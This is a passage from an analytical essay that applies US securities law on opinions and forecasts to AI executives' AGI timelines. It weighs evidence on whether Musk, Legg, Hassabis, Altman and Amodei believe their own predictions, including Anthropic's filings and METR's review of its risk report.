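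Rule 175, an SEC rule on forecasts in official filings, also protects a company unless someone shows that it lacked a reasonable basis for the forecast or made it in bad faith. Bell made her forecast in good faith, but if she skipped half the evidence, she may not have had a reasonable basis for it.

### How an honest opinion can mislead

A company must file a registration statement before selling shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if this document contains an untrue statement of a material fact, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable investor. They can also sue if leaving out a material fact makes the document's statements misleading. Either way, they don't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them.

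The leading case on opinions is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes and received payments from drug manufacturers. Its registration statement said that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued it, alleging that some of the payments were illegal kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued too, arguing that Omnicare's statements about its contracts were untrue, but without accusing anyone of lying.

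The trial court dismissed the case because the funds had not alleged that Omnicare's officers knew they were breaking the law. The appeals court revived it, holding that an opinion could be an untrue statement of fact if it was objectively wrong, even if the company believed it. The Supreme Court rejected that view. In the Court's ruling, Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, not knowing that a competitor has just overtaken them. Her statement is untrue, but it would be true if she had said "I believe" they have the highest resolution, because she does believe it.

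Anyone who states an opinion therefore asserts at least the fact that they hold it. Suppose a prospectus contains the sentence "We expect human-level AI within three years." If Lang is responsible for the sentence and privately expects it to take ten, the sentence is untrue on the day he files it. If Bell is responsible for it, the sentence is a true report of her belief, even if human-level AI takes 20 years.

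The Court made an exception for a liar who turns out to be right. If the chief executive thought her televisions were second best but they were in fact the best, she would not be liable under Section 11. The Court reasoned that her statement was unlikely to harm anyone and that punishing an "unclean heart" might encourage pointless lawsuits. If AGI does arrive in three years, Lang's investors will likewise have little to sue over. Clifford, by contrast, thought his shipowner was just as guilty if he got lucky.

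A sincere opinion can also contain a false statement of fact. Suppose Bell's prospectus says, "We expect human-level AI within three years because our latest model already does the work of a junior engineer." If the model can't do that work, the company may be liable for the claim that it can, even though Bell believes the whole sentence.

Omnicare argued that a sincere opinion could never mislead investors by leaving something out. The Court disagreed because investors may reasonably make assumptions about how a company reached its opinion. They expect that the opinion "fairly aligns with the information in the issuer's possession at the time", where the issuer is the company selling the shares. A company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" may therefore mislead them if it did not consult a lawyer or if its lawyers advised otherwise.

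This part of the decision is the most dangerous for Bell. Suppose her research department has tested the company's models and sent her a report concluding that human-level AI is at least eight years away. She finds the report boring and never reads past the first page. The prospectus gives her three-year forecast without mentioning the report. Bell is sincere, but the company still has the report, so a court could find that the forecast misled investors about its basis.

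The result might be different if the only contrary evidence were a memo from one sceptical engineer. The Court said that an opinion isn't misleading merely because a company knows of a fact that points the other way, since investors understand that people weigh competing evidence. Disclosing in the prospectus that its own researchers expected eight years would also help Bell's company. According to a summary on LexBlog, courts must also consider hedges, disclaimers and industry customs. Bell's lawyers could argue that everyone knows AGI timelines are partly guesswork. The investors could reply that they expected more from a prospectus, a carefully worded legal document, than from a podcast.

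Investors must identify particular facts about what the company knew or what inquiries it made, not just complain that it didn't explain its opinion. The Court admitted that this is "no small task", as White & Case note in their summary of the decision. It did not decide whether Omnicare's investors had done this, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

The same rule could apply to a careful speaker like Lang if he wrote "We could have human-level AI within three years." The sentence is true if he gives that outcome a 15% chance. But if he has an internal forecast with a middle estimate of ten years and leaves it out, investors could argue that he misled them about what the company's own work showed.

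Section 11 gives individuals a defence that the company lacks. Bell would sign the registration statement as chief executive, so investors could sue her too. To use the defence, she would have to prove that she had investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds for her belief, not just that she was sincere. This requirement to investigate is close to the duty that Clifford thought the shipowner had neglected.

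### Recklessness and wilful blindness

Most of what executives say about AGI isn't in a registration statement. Investors who rely on an interview or a private pitch usually have to sue for fraud under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires proof of the speaker's state of mind. Lawyers have also tried to apply *Omnicare* to these suits, but it was decided under Section 11, which doesn't require proof of intent. Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* describes this mismatch. A misleading omission is therefore only part of what investors must prove under Section 10(b).

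Plaintiffs in securities fraud cases don't always have to prove that the speaker knew the truth. Federal appeals courts also accept recklessness, which they commonly define as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates an obvious or known danger of misleading investors. Ordinary carelessness, or negligence, isn't enough. Wilful blindness is closer to knowledge than recklessness is. In a 2011 patent case about copied deep fryers, the Supreme Court said that a wilfully blind person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must deliberately avoid learning of it.

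Bell could fall anywhere on this scale, depending on how she came by her belief:

| State of mind | What Bell does | Fraud suit without the safe harbour | Actual-knowledge route of the safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Skips reports of failures because they bore her, and never suspects a problem | Protected | Protected |
| Recklessness | Hears twice from her head of research that tests contradict her forecast, and repeats it without looking at them | Can be liable | Protected |
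| Wilful blindness | Strongly suspects that the tests point to eight years, and tells staff not to send her the results | Can be liable | Unsettled |
| Actual knowledge | Accepts that the tests point to eight years, and says three | Can be liable | Not protected |

The executive who told his assistant to stop forwarding pessimistic papers looks wilfully blind, but a court would need to know why he gave that instruction. If he strongly suspected that the papers were right, he meets both parts of the test. If he thought they were mistaken and would only discourage him, he avoided the evidence deliberately but lacked the suspicion that the test requires. The case against him is also harder to prove if he had forgotten the instruction by the time he made the forecast, because courts generally look at what a speaker knew or believed when he spoke.

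People who deceive themselves in the way Mele describes will mostly be negligent or reckless. Even if they say they felt no doubt, a court can infer recklessness from a danger so obvious that they must have noticed it. The stronger the warnings Bell received, the less it helps her to say that she never thought about them.

The difference between recklessness and knowledge also affects how much a defendant pays. Under the U.S. Code, reckless conduct doesn't count as a knowing violation when a court divides the damages. Suppose investors lose $100 million and a jury finds Bell 30% responsible. She would normally owe $30 million if she was reckless, but if she knew the forecast was false, investors could collect the whole $100 million from her, and she would have to seek the rest from the others responsible.

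The SEC has an easier task than private investors because it needs to prove only negligence for some claims about the sale of securities. It could pursue a sincere executive who was careless with the evidence, so its decision to bring a case may not mean that it thinks she lied.

The actual-knowledge route gives executives a reason not to read pessimistic reports. Bell can lose her protection if she reads the report, accepts its conclusion and still says three years, but she probably keeps it if she never reads the report. Congress had a reason to accept this risk, since if investors could sue over every careless forecast, many executives would publish none, and investors would lose the useful ones. Section 11 creates the opposite incentive in an IPO, because the company can be liable for leaving out a report that its chief executive never opened.

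### Claims too vague to rely on

Courts also dismiss many claims as puffery, meaning vague praise or optimism that no reasonable investor would rely on. "Our AI will change the world" would probably qualify. Kagan contrasted "mere puffery" with the claim about television resolution, which was definite enough to check. This defence doesn't depend on sincerity. Lang can say the future is bright while privately expecting bankruptcy, although he may be liable if he adds a false factual claim about his company's finances.

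"We expect human-level AI within three years" falls somewhere between these examples. It includes a date, but "human-level AI" has no agreed meaning. The claim would be easier to test if the prospectus used the definition in OpenAI's charter, and easier still if it named the tests a model had to pass. Defining the term makes the forecast more useful to investors but also makes the company easier to sue, so a cautious lawyer might prefer to leave the definition out.

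The reasonable investor is a legal standard that real investors can fall short of, as small investors did when they trusted affiliated analysts. A court may decide that nobody should have relied on a chief executive's enthusiasm, even though many people did.

### Cases about AI that already exists

American authorities call false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI "AI washing". The clearest cases concern present facts. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results* describes the SEC's April 2025 charges against the founder of an AI company, who allegedly raised over $42 million through misleading statements about its use of AI. The company, Nate, ran a shopping app. Prosecutors also brought criminal charges, saying that Nate claimed to complete purchases automatically when overseas workers were completing them by hand.

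The Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) announced charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and identity theft against the founder of AllHere Education. Prosecutors accused her of inflating the company's revenue and list of customers. The case involved AI only because the company's products were AI tools for schools.

These claims, like the one about Bell's bank balance, concern present facts. A founder can check whether software or a person is placing the orders, so it is hard for her to argue that she was sincerely mistaken. Prosecutors can also prove the claim false without waiting three years. Exaggerating what a model does today is therefore legally riskier than exaggerating what it will do later, even if the forecast brings in more money.

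Prentice (2026), in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, reports that the SEC is now looking more broadly at what AI companies tell investors, amid worries about a bubble and about circular deals, in which, for example, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its products. David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, said he wanted investors to have accurate information about what they were getting into. According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, his staff are looking for companies that fail to properly disclose their use of AI and for people who use AI to trick social media users. Neither concern is directly about a sincere forecast that fails.

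The SEC can't pursue everyone. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026, down from 583 two years earlier. Woodcock's priorities include fraud, harm to small investors and charges against individuals. WilmerHale's lawyers expect the SEC's use of AI to speed up its document review, which could make it easier to find private emails that contradict public forecasts.

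Corso (2026), in *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*, reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins suggested a new safe harbour to protect public companies from lawsuits over a failure to report how highly publicised events affected their business. The suggestion concerned disclosures about events, not long-range forecasts.

In the two years to early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether an executive's AGI timeline misled investors. The rules for opinions and forward-looking statements would apply, but nobody knows how judges will treat a forecast when experts disagree by decades and the company helps define AGI.

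### Forecasts for voters and legislators

Securities law protects people who buy and sell investments. If Bell tells voters that AGI will arrive in three years and they support a policy because of it, they can't sue her for securities fraud. They can't sue a campaigner for securities fraud for exaggerating a danger either. But an executive can still be liable for what he says at a public event, because investors may be listening and may trade on it.

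Congress has more protection than voters, but mainly against deliberate lies. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a congressional investigation. A witness under oath also commits perjury if he wilfully states something material that he doesn't believe to be true. If Lang swore to a committee that he expected AGI within three years, prosecutors could charge him if they could prove he expected it in ten. Bell could give the same testimony without committing perjury, even if she had ignored every report that contradicted it. Even Lang would generally be safe from prosecution if he said it in a private meeting with a senator, without an oath or an investigation.

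## Do AI company leaders believe their own timelines?

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis have all publicly said when they expect AI to match or surpass people, and all of them run organisations that benefit from these forecasts. No private emails like Henry Blodget's appear to have surfaced in which any of them gives a different date. The other tests still apply, but their results differ between leaders.

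A short timeline helps a company raise money. According to Euronews' *What we know about AI giant Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO plans* (2026), Anthropic is seeking a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, which would be hard to justify if AI were about to stall. Short timelines also attract engineers who want to be there when AGI arrives and politicians who want to prepare for it. But a leader whose prediction fails loses credibility, an alarming forecast invites regulation, and a company that buys computers for a boom that comes late can go bankrupt.

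### Elon Musk's moving date

In April 2024 Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". The end of 2025 passed without such a system. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) compares the two forecasts in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* and concludes that Musk simply moved the date from 2025 to 2027.

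The two forecasts differ slightly, since the later one leaves out physical work. But Musk has postponed another forecast in nearly the same words. In 2024 he also said that AI would probably exceed all humans combined in five years. In July 2026 he again said five years, according to Ingham's *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (2026). Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026) makes clear that he meant the intelligence of humanity as a whole.

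A sincere forecaster may postpone a date when progress disappoints him. Musk's end-of-next-year forecast moved back by 24 months while 29 months went by, so the predicted wait got only five months shorter. Lang might also keep postponing his date, because he needs AGI to keep seeming close so that he can raise money. Bell might do the same if she explained away each missed date, and an executive who had never worked out a date might too.

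Musk explained his 2024 forecast by saying that the amount of AI hardware coming online was growing at least tenfold every nine months, which is about 21-fold a year. In February 2026 Amodei estimated that the industry's new data centre capacity was growing roughly threefold a year. He was measuring electricity, and newer chips do more with each watt, but that can't plausibly explain a sevenfold gap. Someone who believed Musk's figure would expect superhuman AI very soon, so the error makes it more plausible that he was sincere, though a liar could also have made the figure up.

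Musk was giving early dates before he founded xAI. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In 2022 he said of 2029, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then" (The Next Web, *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet*, 2022). He gave 2029 as an outer limit, not a middle estimate, so the much earlier date he gave in 2024 doesn't show that founding xAI shortened his timeline. He also had incentives before xAI, since Tesla's share price depended partly on self-driving cars. Fortune (2024) notes that his forecasts are often premature, especially for products he is trying to sell.

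Marcus has repeatedly challenged Musk to bet. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, disputed Musk's forecast for 2029. Marcus offered $1 million against the 2024 forecast, and in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* he relayed an investor's offer to raise the bet to $10 million. He offered another $1 million in 2026. Marcus says Musk did not respond to either $1 million offer.

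Musk's silence is weak evidence that he doubts his own timeline. To someone with a trillion dollars, a million is like ten cents to someone with $100,000. Winning it would matter little to him, and accepting the bet would give a persistent critic a lot of publicity. Accepting wouldn't have shown much either, because he could easily afford to lose.

One private email suggests that Musk takes fast AI progress seriously. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, he told its leaders that the organisation needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should forget about competing with Google. OpenAI published the email in 2024 while defending itself against his lawsuit. The email gives no date for AGI, but he would have had less reason to insist on immediate funding if he had privately thought AI was decades away.

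Mehta (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* that by September 2026 Musk was saying AI could outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. Within a month, he had widened the claim from digital work to all fields and extended the deadline by up to a year. This looks more like improvisation than a considered estimate or a calculated lie.

### A forecast older than DeepMind

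Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis in 2010, had published his forecast on his blog the previous December. He thought 2025 was the most likely year for roughly human-level AI. The average of his forecast was 2028, because he gave some weight to much later dates, and he was 90% confident that such AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He wrote that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years.

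At the end of 2011 Legg repeated the same two years and said that his probabilities followed a log-normal distribution, a bell curve stretched towards later dates. The median of such a distribution lies between the most likely year and the average, and for his figures it is about 2027. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

| Forecast | Earlier version | Later version | Years between them | Years the date moved |
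|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI beats any one person, later anyone at digital work | April 2024: end of 2025 | August 2026: end of 2027 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Musk: AI exceeds all humans combined | April 2024: 2029 | July 2026: 2031 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Legg: even chance of human-level AI | December 2009: about 2027 | October 2023: 2028 | 13.8 | About 1 |

Legg published his forecast before he co-founded DeepMind, so it can't have been produced by the company's need for investors or by Google, which bought the company in 2014. He did have some incentives in 2009, since he had once worked for an AI start-up and may have been hoping to found his own. But few investors then would have been impressed by a prediction of human-level AI, which most researchers considered eccentric. It is much more likely that Legg co-founded an AI company because of his timeline than that he adopted the timeline because of the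 company, which makes him a good example of selection.

Legg may also be sticking to his date out of stubbornness after publishing it for years, as some stock analysts do with their forecasts. He has more recently applied the 2028 date to what he calls "minimal AGI", which may be easier to reach than what he had in mind in 2009. Neither point suggests that he is misreporting his beliefs.

The evidence for Hassabis is similar but weaker. He has often said that DeepMind's founders expected in 2010 that their project would take about 20 years, which would mean 2030. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he still put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50%. However, he is recalling the 2010 forecast from memory, and people tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. Legg's blog posts do show that one other founder had similar dates in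 mind.

Hassabis gives longer timelines than Musk or Amodei, although he competes with them for the same researchers. If he chose his timelines to please recruits, he would have a reason to match Musk's and Amodei's. He has less need to please investors, because Google pays for his work.

### Sam Altman's changing terms

Altman rarely puts a date on a prediction that an outsider could check. In a September 2024 essay, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might arrive in "a few thousand days". If a few thousand means 2,000 to 4,000, the range runs from March 2030 to September 2035. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and that August he said AGI was not a very useful term.

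Two months later he gave firmer dates. OpenAI wanted an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026, and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. But he called these goals and said the company might fail to meet them, so the dates don't show how likely he thought success was.

These statements don't contradict each other, because each is about something different. A sincere person whose idea of AGI was still changing could have made all of them, but so could someone who wanted investors to hear that AGI was coming soon without ever giving them a forecast that could be proven wrong.

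Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made some of Altman's private messages public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first. This suggests he took advanced AI seriously before he had a company to promote. But he gave no date. He was also proposing a project to a rich potential backer, so the email was a kind of pitch even though it was private.

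The lawsuit also produced testimony about Altman's honesty. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, confirmed in a deposition that he had written a memo for the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever's complaint was about how Altman dealt with his executives. If accurate, it is a reason to trust Altman's word less in general, but it doesn't show when he privately expects AGI. No one appears to have reported a message from the case in which he gives a date that conflicts with his public ones.

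OpenAI's spending doesn't settle the question either. In November 2025 Altman said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. At that rate it would take 70 years to earn the money. He evidently expected enormous growth, or expected others to bear most of the loss if it didn't come. Enormous growth doesn't require AGI by any particular date, and a chief executive can take risks with his company that he wouldn't take with his own money.

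### Why Amodei didn't buy more computers

Amodei's spending raises the question of whether he believes his own timelines. In February 2026 he told Patel that he was 95% to 99% sure of getting "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He thought there was about an even chance of getting it within one to two years, or perhaps one to three. Anthropic had separately predicted AI with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner by late 2026 or early 2027. Patel asked why, given these forecasts, Anthropic wasn't buying as much computing power as it could get. He thought such caution made more sense for someone with more moderate timelines.

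Amodei answered that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At fivefold growth, it would reach only $250 billion by the end of 2027. A company has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead, so he could commit to $1 trillion a year of computing power starting at the end of 2027, but Anthropic would go bankrupt if revenue then came to even $800 billion.

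He was also less sure about the timing of revenue than about the technology. He thought the trillions in revenue might take another year or two after the geniuses arrive, or conceivably five. Curing a disease, for example, requires trials, factories and regulatory approval as well as a discovery.

Suppose an executive thinks the technology has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it does arrive, she thinks there is a 40% chance that customers will already be spending enough to cover a $1 trillion bill. She then has a 20% chance of being able to pay it. A sceptic who gives the technology only a 10% chance, but agrees with her about customer spending, would have a 4% chance. Both should refuse to sign, so Amodei's refusal doesn't show which of them he resembles.

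Patel reasonably replied that a company with a country of geniuses wouldn't have to wait for customers, because it could put the geniuses to work on its own projects, including better AI. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run one. Amodei answered that the geniuses might arrive in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, and the company would be bankrupt before they could help. Amodei hadn't claimed to be certain of a date, and a one-year delay is well within the uncertainty he had just described, so his caution doesn't contradict his forecast.

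Two months before the interview, he had described a rule for buying. The Decoder quotes him as wanting to be able to pay even in a "10th percentile" scenario, meaning he expected to do better nine times out of ten. If he follows that rule, his purchases show how bad he thinks things could get, but his middle estimate could be two years or six without changing what he buys.

Prudence is also good for business, because it appeals to investors who worry about a bubble. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reports that Amodei criticised unnamed companies for taking on too much risk, and he told Fortune (2026) that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre. He may be telling enthusiasts that AGI is near and worried investors that he is careful, but he said both things to Patel in the same conversation and explained how they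 fit together.

Anthropic's later financial results support his explanation. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of $68 billion, already more than fivefold growth would have produced by December. The company spent $5.0 billion that quarter on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than power reserved years ahead. This spending was a main reason for its loss. Amodei had told Patel that he accepted the risk of having more demand than he could serve, which is roughly what happened.

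By November, Anthropic had signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, and almost seven times the $131 billion that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the company had on hand. The commitments are good evidence that Amodei, its chief executive, believes in fast commercial growth, since signing them would have been reckless if he secretly expected AI to stall. They are weaker evidence about when he expects AGI. They run over about two decades and average around $45 billion a year, so someone who expected AGI in ten years, and healthy sales until then, might have signed them too.

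He made a modest claim about how much AI was already helping Anthropic, telling Patel that coding models were speeding up the company's work by perhaps 15% to 20%, up from 5% six months earlier. An executive inflating his claims for investors could easily have given a higher number, since nobody outside the company could check it.

Amodei was less careful about the possibility that he was fooling himself. Patel brought up a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but actually got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that commercial pressure left Anthropic "zero time for feeling like we're productive when we're not". A company under pressure does find out quickly about some mistakes, such as misreading its bank balance. But a new model also depends on added chips and staff, so a successful launch doesn't show how much AI assistance contributed.

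Amodei also remembers his old forecast as firmer than it was. He told Patel that in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he had said powerful AI would come "in 2026, maybe 2027". In the essay, he wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Mentioning that caveat would have helped protect his reputation, so forgetting it is more typical of someone who has grown more confident in his forecast than of someone lying about it.

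### What Anthropic told investors and evaluators

Company leaders risk little by making a wrong forecast in an interview, but a wrong forecast in a registration statement can lead to lawsuits, and the statutory safe harbour for forecasts doesn't cover an IPO. Anthropic's filings are therefore a useful check on what its leaders say elsewhere.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's filing. The most relevant passage is about a threshold in the company's safety policy, which Anthropic reaches if AI doubles the pace at which its models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two used to. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice such an acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened once, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold,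 based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

That is a forecast, and Anthropic made it in a document where an insincere statement of expectation could count as an untrue statement of fact. The forecast also fits the rest of the company's plan. Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that the core of the business is getting AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't.

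The filing is imperfect evidence of belief, because Anthropic also had an interest in including the passage. Companies list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, and this risk would excite many buyers. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Lawyers tend to remove dates, so the lack of a date doesn't mean that Amodei doubts what he told Patel. But the passage doesn't commit the company to his timeline of one to three years.

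Three months earlier, in the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic had instead put the gain below a factor of two, though it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

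In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then. It thought the public version understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic described the same question differently to the public and to an evaluator. This comparison resembles the test that caught some stock analysts. If the company only wanted to appear to be progressing quickly, it would have rounded 1.97 up. But it had reasons to round down, since crossing the threshold would bring extra safety work and outside scrutiny, and might alarm governments.

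The figure was 1.97, so "less than two" was true, but it would be paltering if Anthropic meant it to reassure people. It may also have been innocent. The company's researchers did think the true figure was probably below two, and most of the relevant researchers at both Anthropic and METR still lean towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed in July. Anthropic's mistake may have been to leave out how close the figure was. METR had similarly found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its reassuring conclusion, partly because a staff survey was poor evidence. The two documents hint at a pattern of reassurance, but they don't prove that Anthropic intended to mislead.

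Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff worked at Anthropic without payment from August to October. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised the staff. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI was adding about 80% to the old pace. Amodei's February figure of 15% to 20% measured something slightly different, but it doesn't look like hype by comparison.

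Anthropic's employees gave a much higher number in informal polls on the company's internal chat, where they said on average that its best model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Some of the difference is real, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon still has to wait for the computers to run it. But a chief executive who relied on how productive his colleagues felt could sincerely reach a timeline that was far too short.

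Outsiders can't check most of the evidence on whether AI company leaders believe their own timelines. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, and said the details could help competitors go faster. Those forecasts are the closest thing to a private timeline that anyone is known to have seen. If they pointed to much later dates than Amodei gives in public, they would be evidence against his sincerity. METR didn't accuse him of insincerity, but its review didn't cover his interviews.

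### What a good record can prove

In Benjamin Todd's scoring of 18 months of AI forecasts, company leaders slightly overestimated progress, while most other groups underestimated it. This weakens a common argument that the leaders misreport their beliefs, which is that their dates are too early for an informed person to believe. People with no stake in AI thought the leaders were exaggerating, but their own forecasts were less accurate.

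However, accuracy can't show that the leaders were sincere. A score compares what someone said with what happened, so it is the same whether or not they believed what they said.

One 18-month period is also a small sample. The leaders read the same news and compete in the same market, so they would all have looked wrong if progress had slowed. Todd mostly scored near-term claims, such as benchmark results and revenue, and a leader might be candid about next year's sales but not about AGI.

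Leaders also know things that outsiders don't. In December 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue would quite possibly pass OpenAI's within a year. By June 2026, when Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year, Fortune was calling the interview prophetic. Amodei had an obvious motive to make the prediction, but he could also see how many orders Anthropic had.

Outsiders' forecasts are sometimes accurate. Epoch AI, a research group, compared survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Because forecasters without a company to promote were about right on one benchmark and too cautious on the other, the leaders' better record in Todd's sample doesn't prove that they had special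 insight.

A bad forecasting record can be more informative if the forecaster doesn't learn from it. A sincere and careful person who keeps predicting dates that are too early should start predicting later ones, or at least give a wider range. Musk has done little of either. That counts as evidence against his being careful, but not against his being sincere, because people with motivated beliefs also fail to learn from their mistakes.

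### People who gain from long timelines

Marcus is also an interested party. He writes a popular newsletter about the failures of AI, and it would be less useful to its readers if AGI arrived next year. He has also staked his reputation on the view that current methods have deep limits.

Marcus passes the test of earlier statements nearly as well as Legg does. By his own account, he has been predicting the limits of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, since 2001, long before such predictions had a large audience. He claims that nearly all of them have held true. But he scored them himself, and someone who has argued one side for 25 years is likely to remember the predictions that went well and judge the doubtful ones kindly.

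Marcus's bets are weaker evidence of what he believes than they seem. He could be fairly sure that Musk wouldn't answer, so the million-dollar offers let him advertise confidence at little risk. But Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept one of his challenges. They agreed on ten difficult tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage gives $20,000.

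Each man's break-even point follows from the stakes:

**break-even chance that AI succeeds = 20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%**

Judged by the money alone, Brundage should accept the bet only if he thinks AI has more than a 91% chance of success. That is a strong claim, and he made it after leaving the company that might have wanted him to make it. Marcus should accept if he thinks the chance is below 91%, so even someone who privately considered AI 80% likely to succeed would have taken his side. Both men say the odds reflect Brundage's confidence rather than any lack of confidence on Marcus's part, which may well be true, but we can't tell from the bet.

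Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has a more direct financial interest. He has founded a company to develop an alternative to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and investors will value it more highly if they think language models will never reach human-level intelligence. But he was already saying they never would when he worked at Meta, even though Meta was spending billions on them, so his financial interest probably didn't create this view.

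The superforecasters' errors show that a sceptic's timeline can be much too long even if the sceptic is neither dishonest nor self-interested. Critics of the AI companies should allow for the same possibility when a leader's timeline is too short.

### Verdicts

None of this evidence shows that a leader deliberately misreported his date for AGI. Anthropic's August report comes closest to misreporting, but it was a company document about the present and it leaned towards slow progress. The verdicts below are only about sincerity.

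| Person | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Strong evidence for belief | Private notes from 2009 or later with a very different date |
| Demis Hassabis | Some evidence for belief | Internal Google plans that assume AGI much later than 2030 |
| Dario Amodei | Moderate evidence for belief | Anthropic's unpublished forecasts, if they point to later dates than his |
| Sam Altman | Undecided | A private estimate that uses a fixed definition of AGI |
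| Elon Musk | Undecided; he may have no settled estimate | Messages in which he gives colleagues a much later date, or admits that he is guessing |
| Gary Marcus | Good evidence for belief | Private remarks that AGI is closer than he tells his readers |

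## Do AI company leaders believe their own warnings about risk?

In 2025 a Threads user asked Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, whether Dario Amodei was an "AI doomer", an "AI hyper" or both. LeCun replied that Amodei was a doomer who kept working on AGI anyway, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. He said Amodei must either be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or have a "huge superiority complex", meaning that he thinks only he is enlightened enough to have such a powerful technology. LeCun also called him "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems".

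These explanations can't all be right. If Amodei is deluded about the dangers, he believes his own warnings and isn't lying. If he is dishonest, he is like Lang, who says what he doesn't believe. If he has a superiority complex, he is more like Bell, because believing that his own company is the safest place to build AI is pleasant as well as profitable. "Morally corrupt" could also describe a leader who sincerely expects a catastrophe and builds AI for the money. He would be honest, but arguably worse than Clifford's shipowner, who had at least persuaded himself that the ship was safe.

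### Are the warnings advertising?

The most common argument that the leaders are insincere is that frightening people is good for business. It resurfaced in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the technology critic Paris Marx (2026) argued that such predictions attract press coverage and impress investors, and that the companies' environmental damage is the greater threat.

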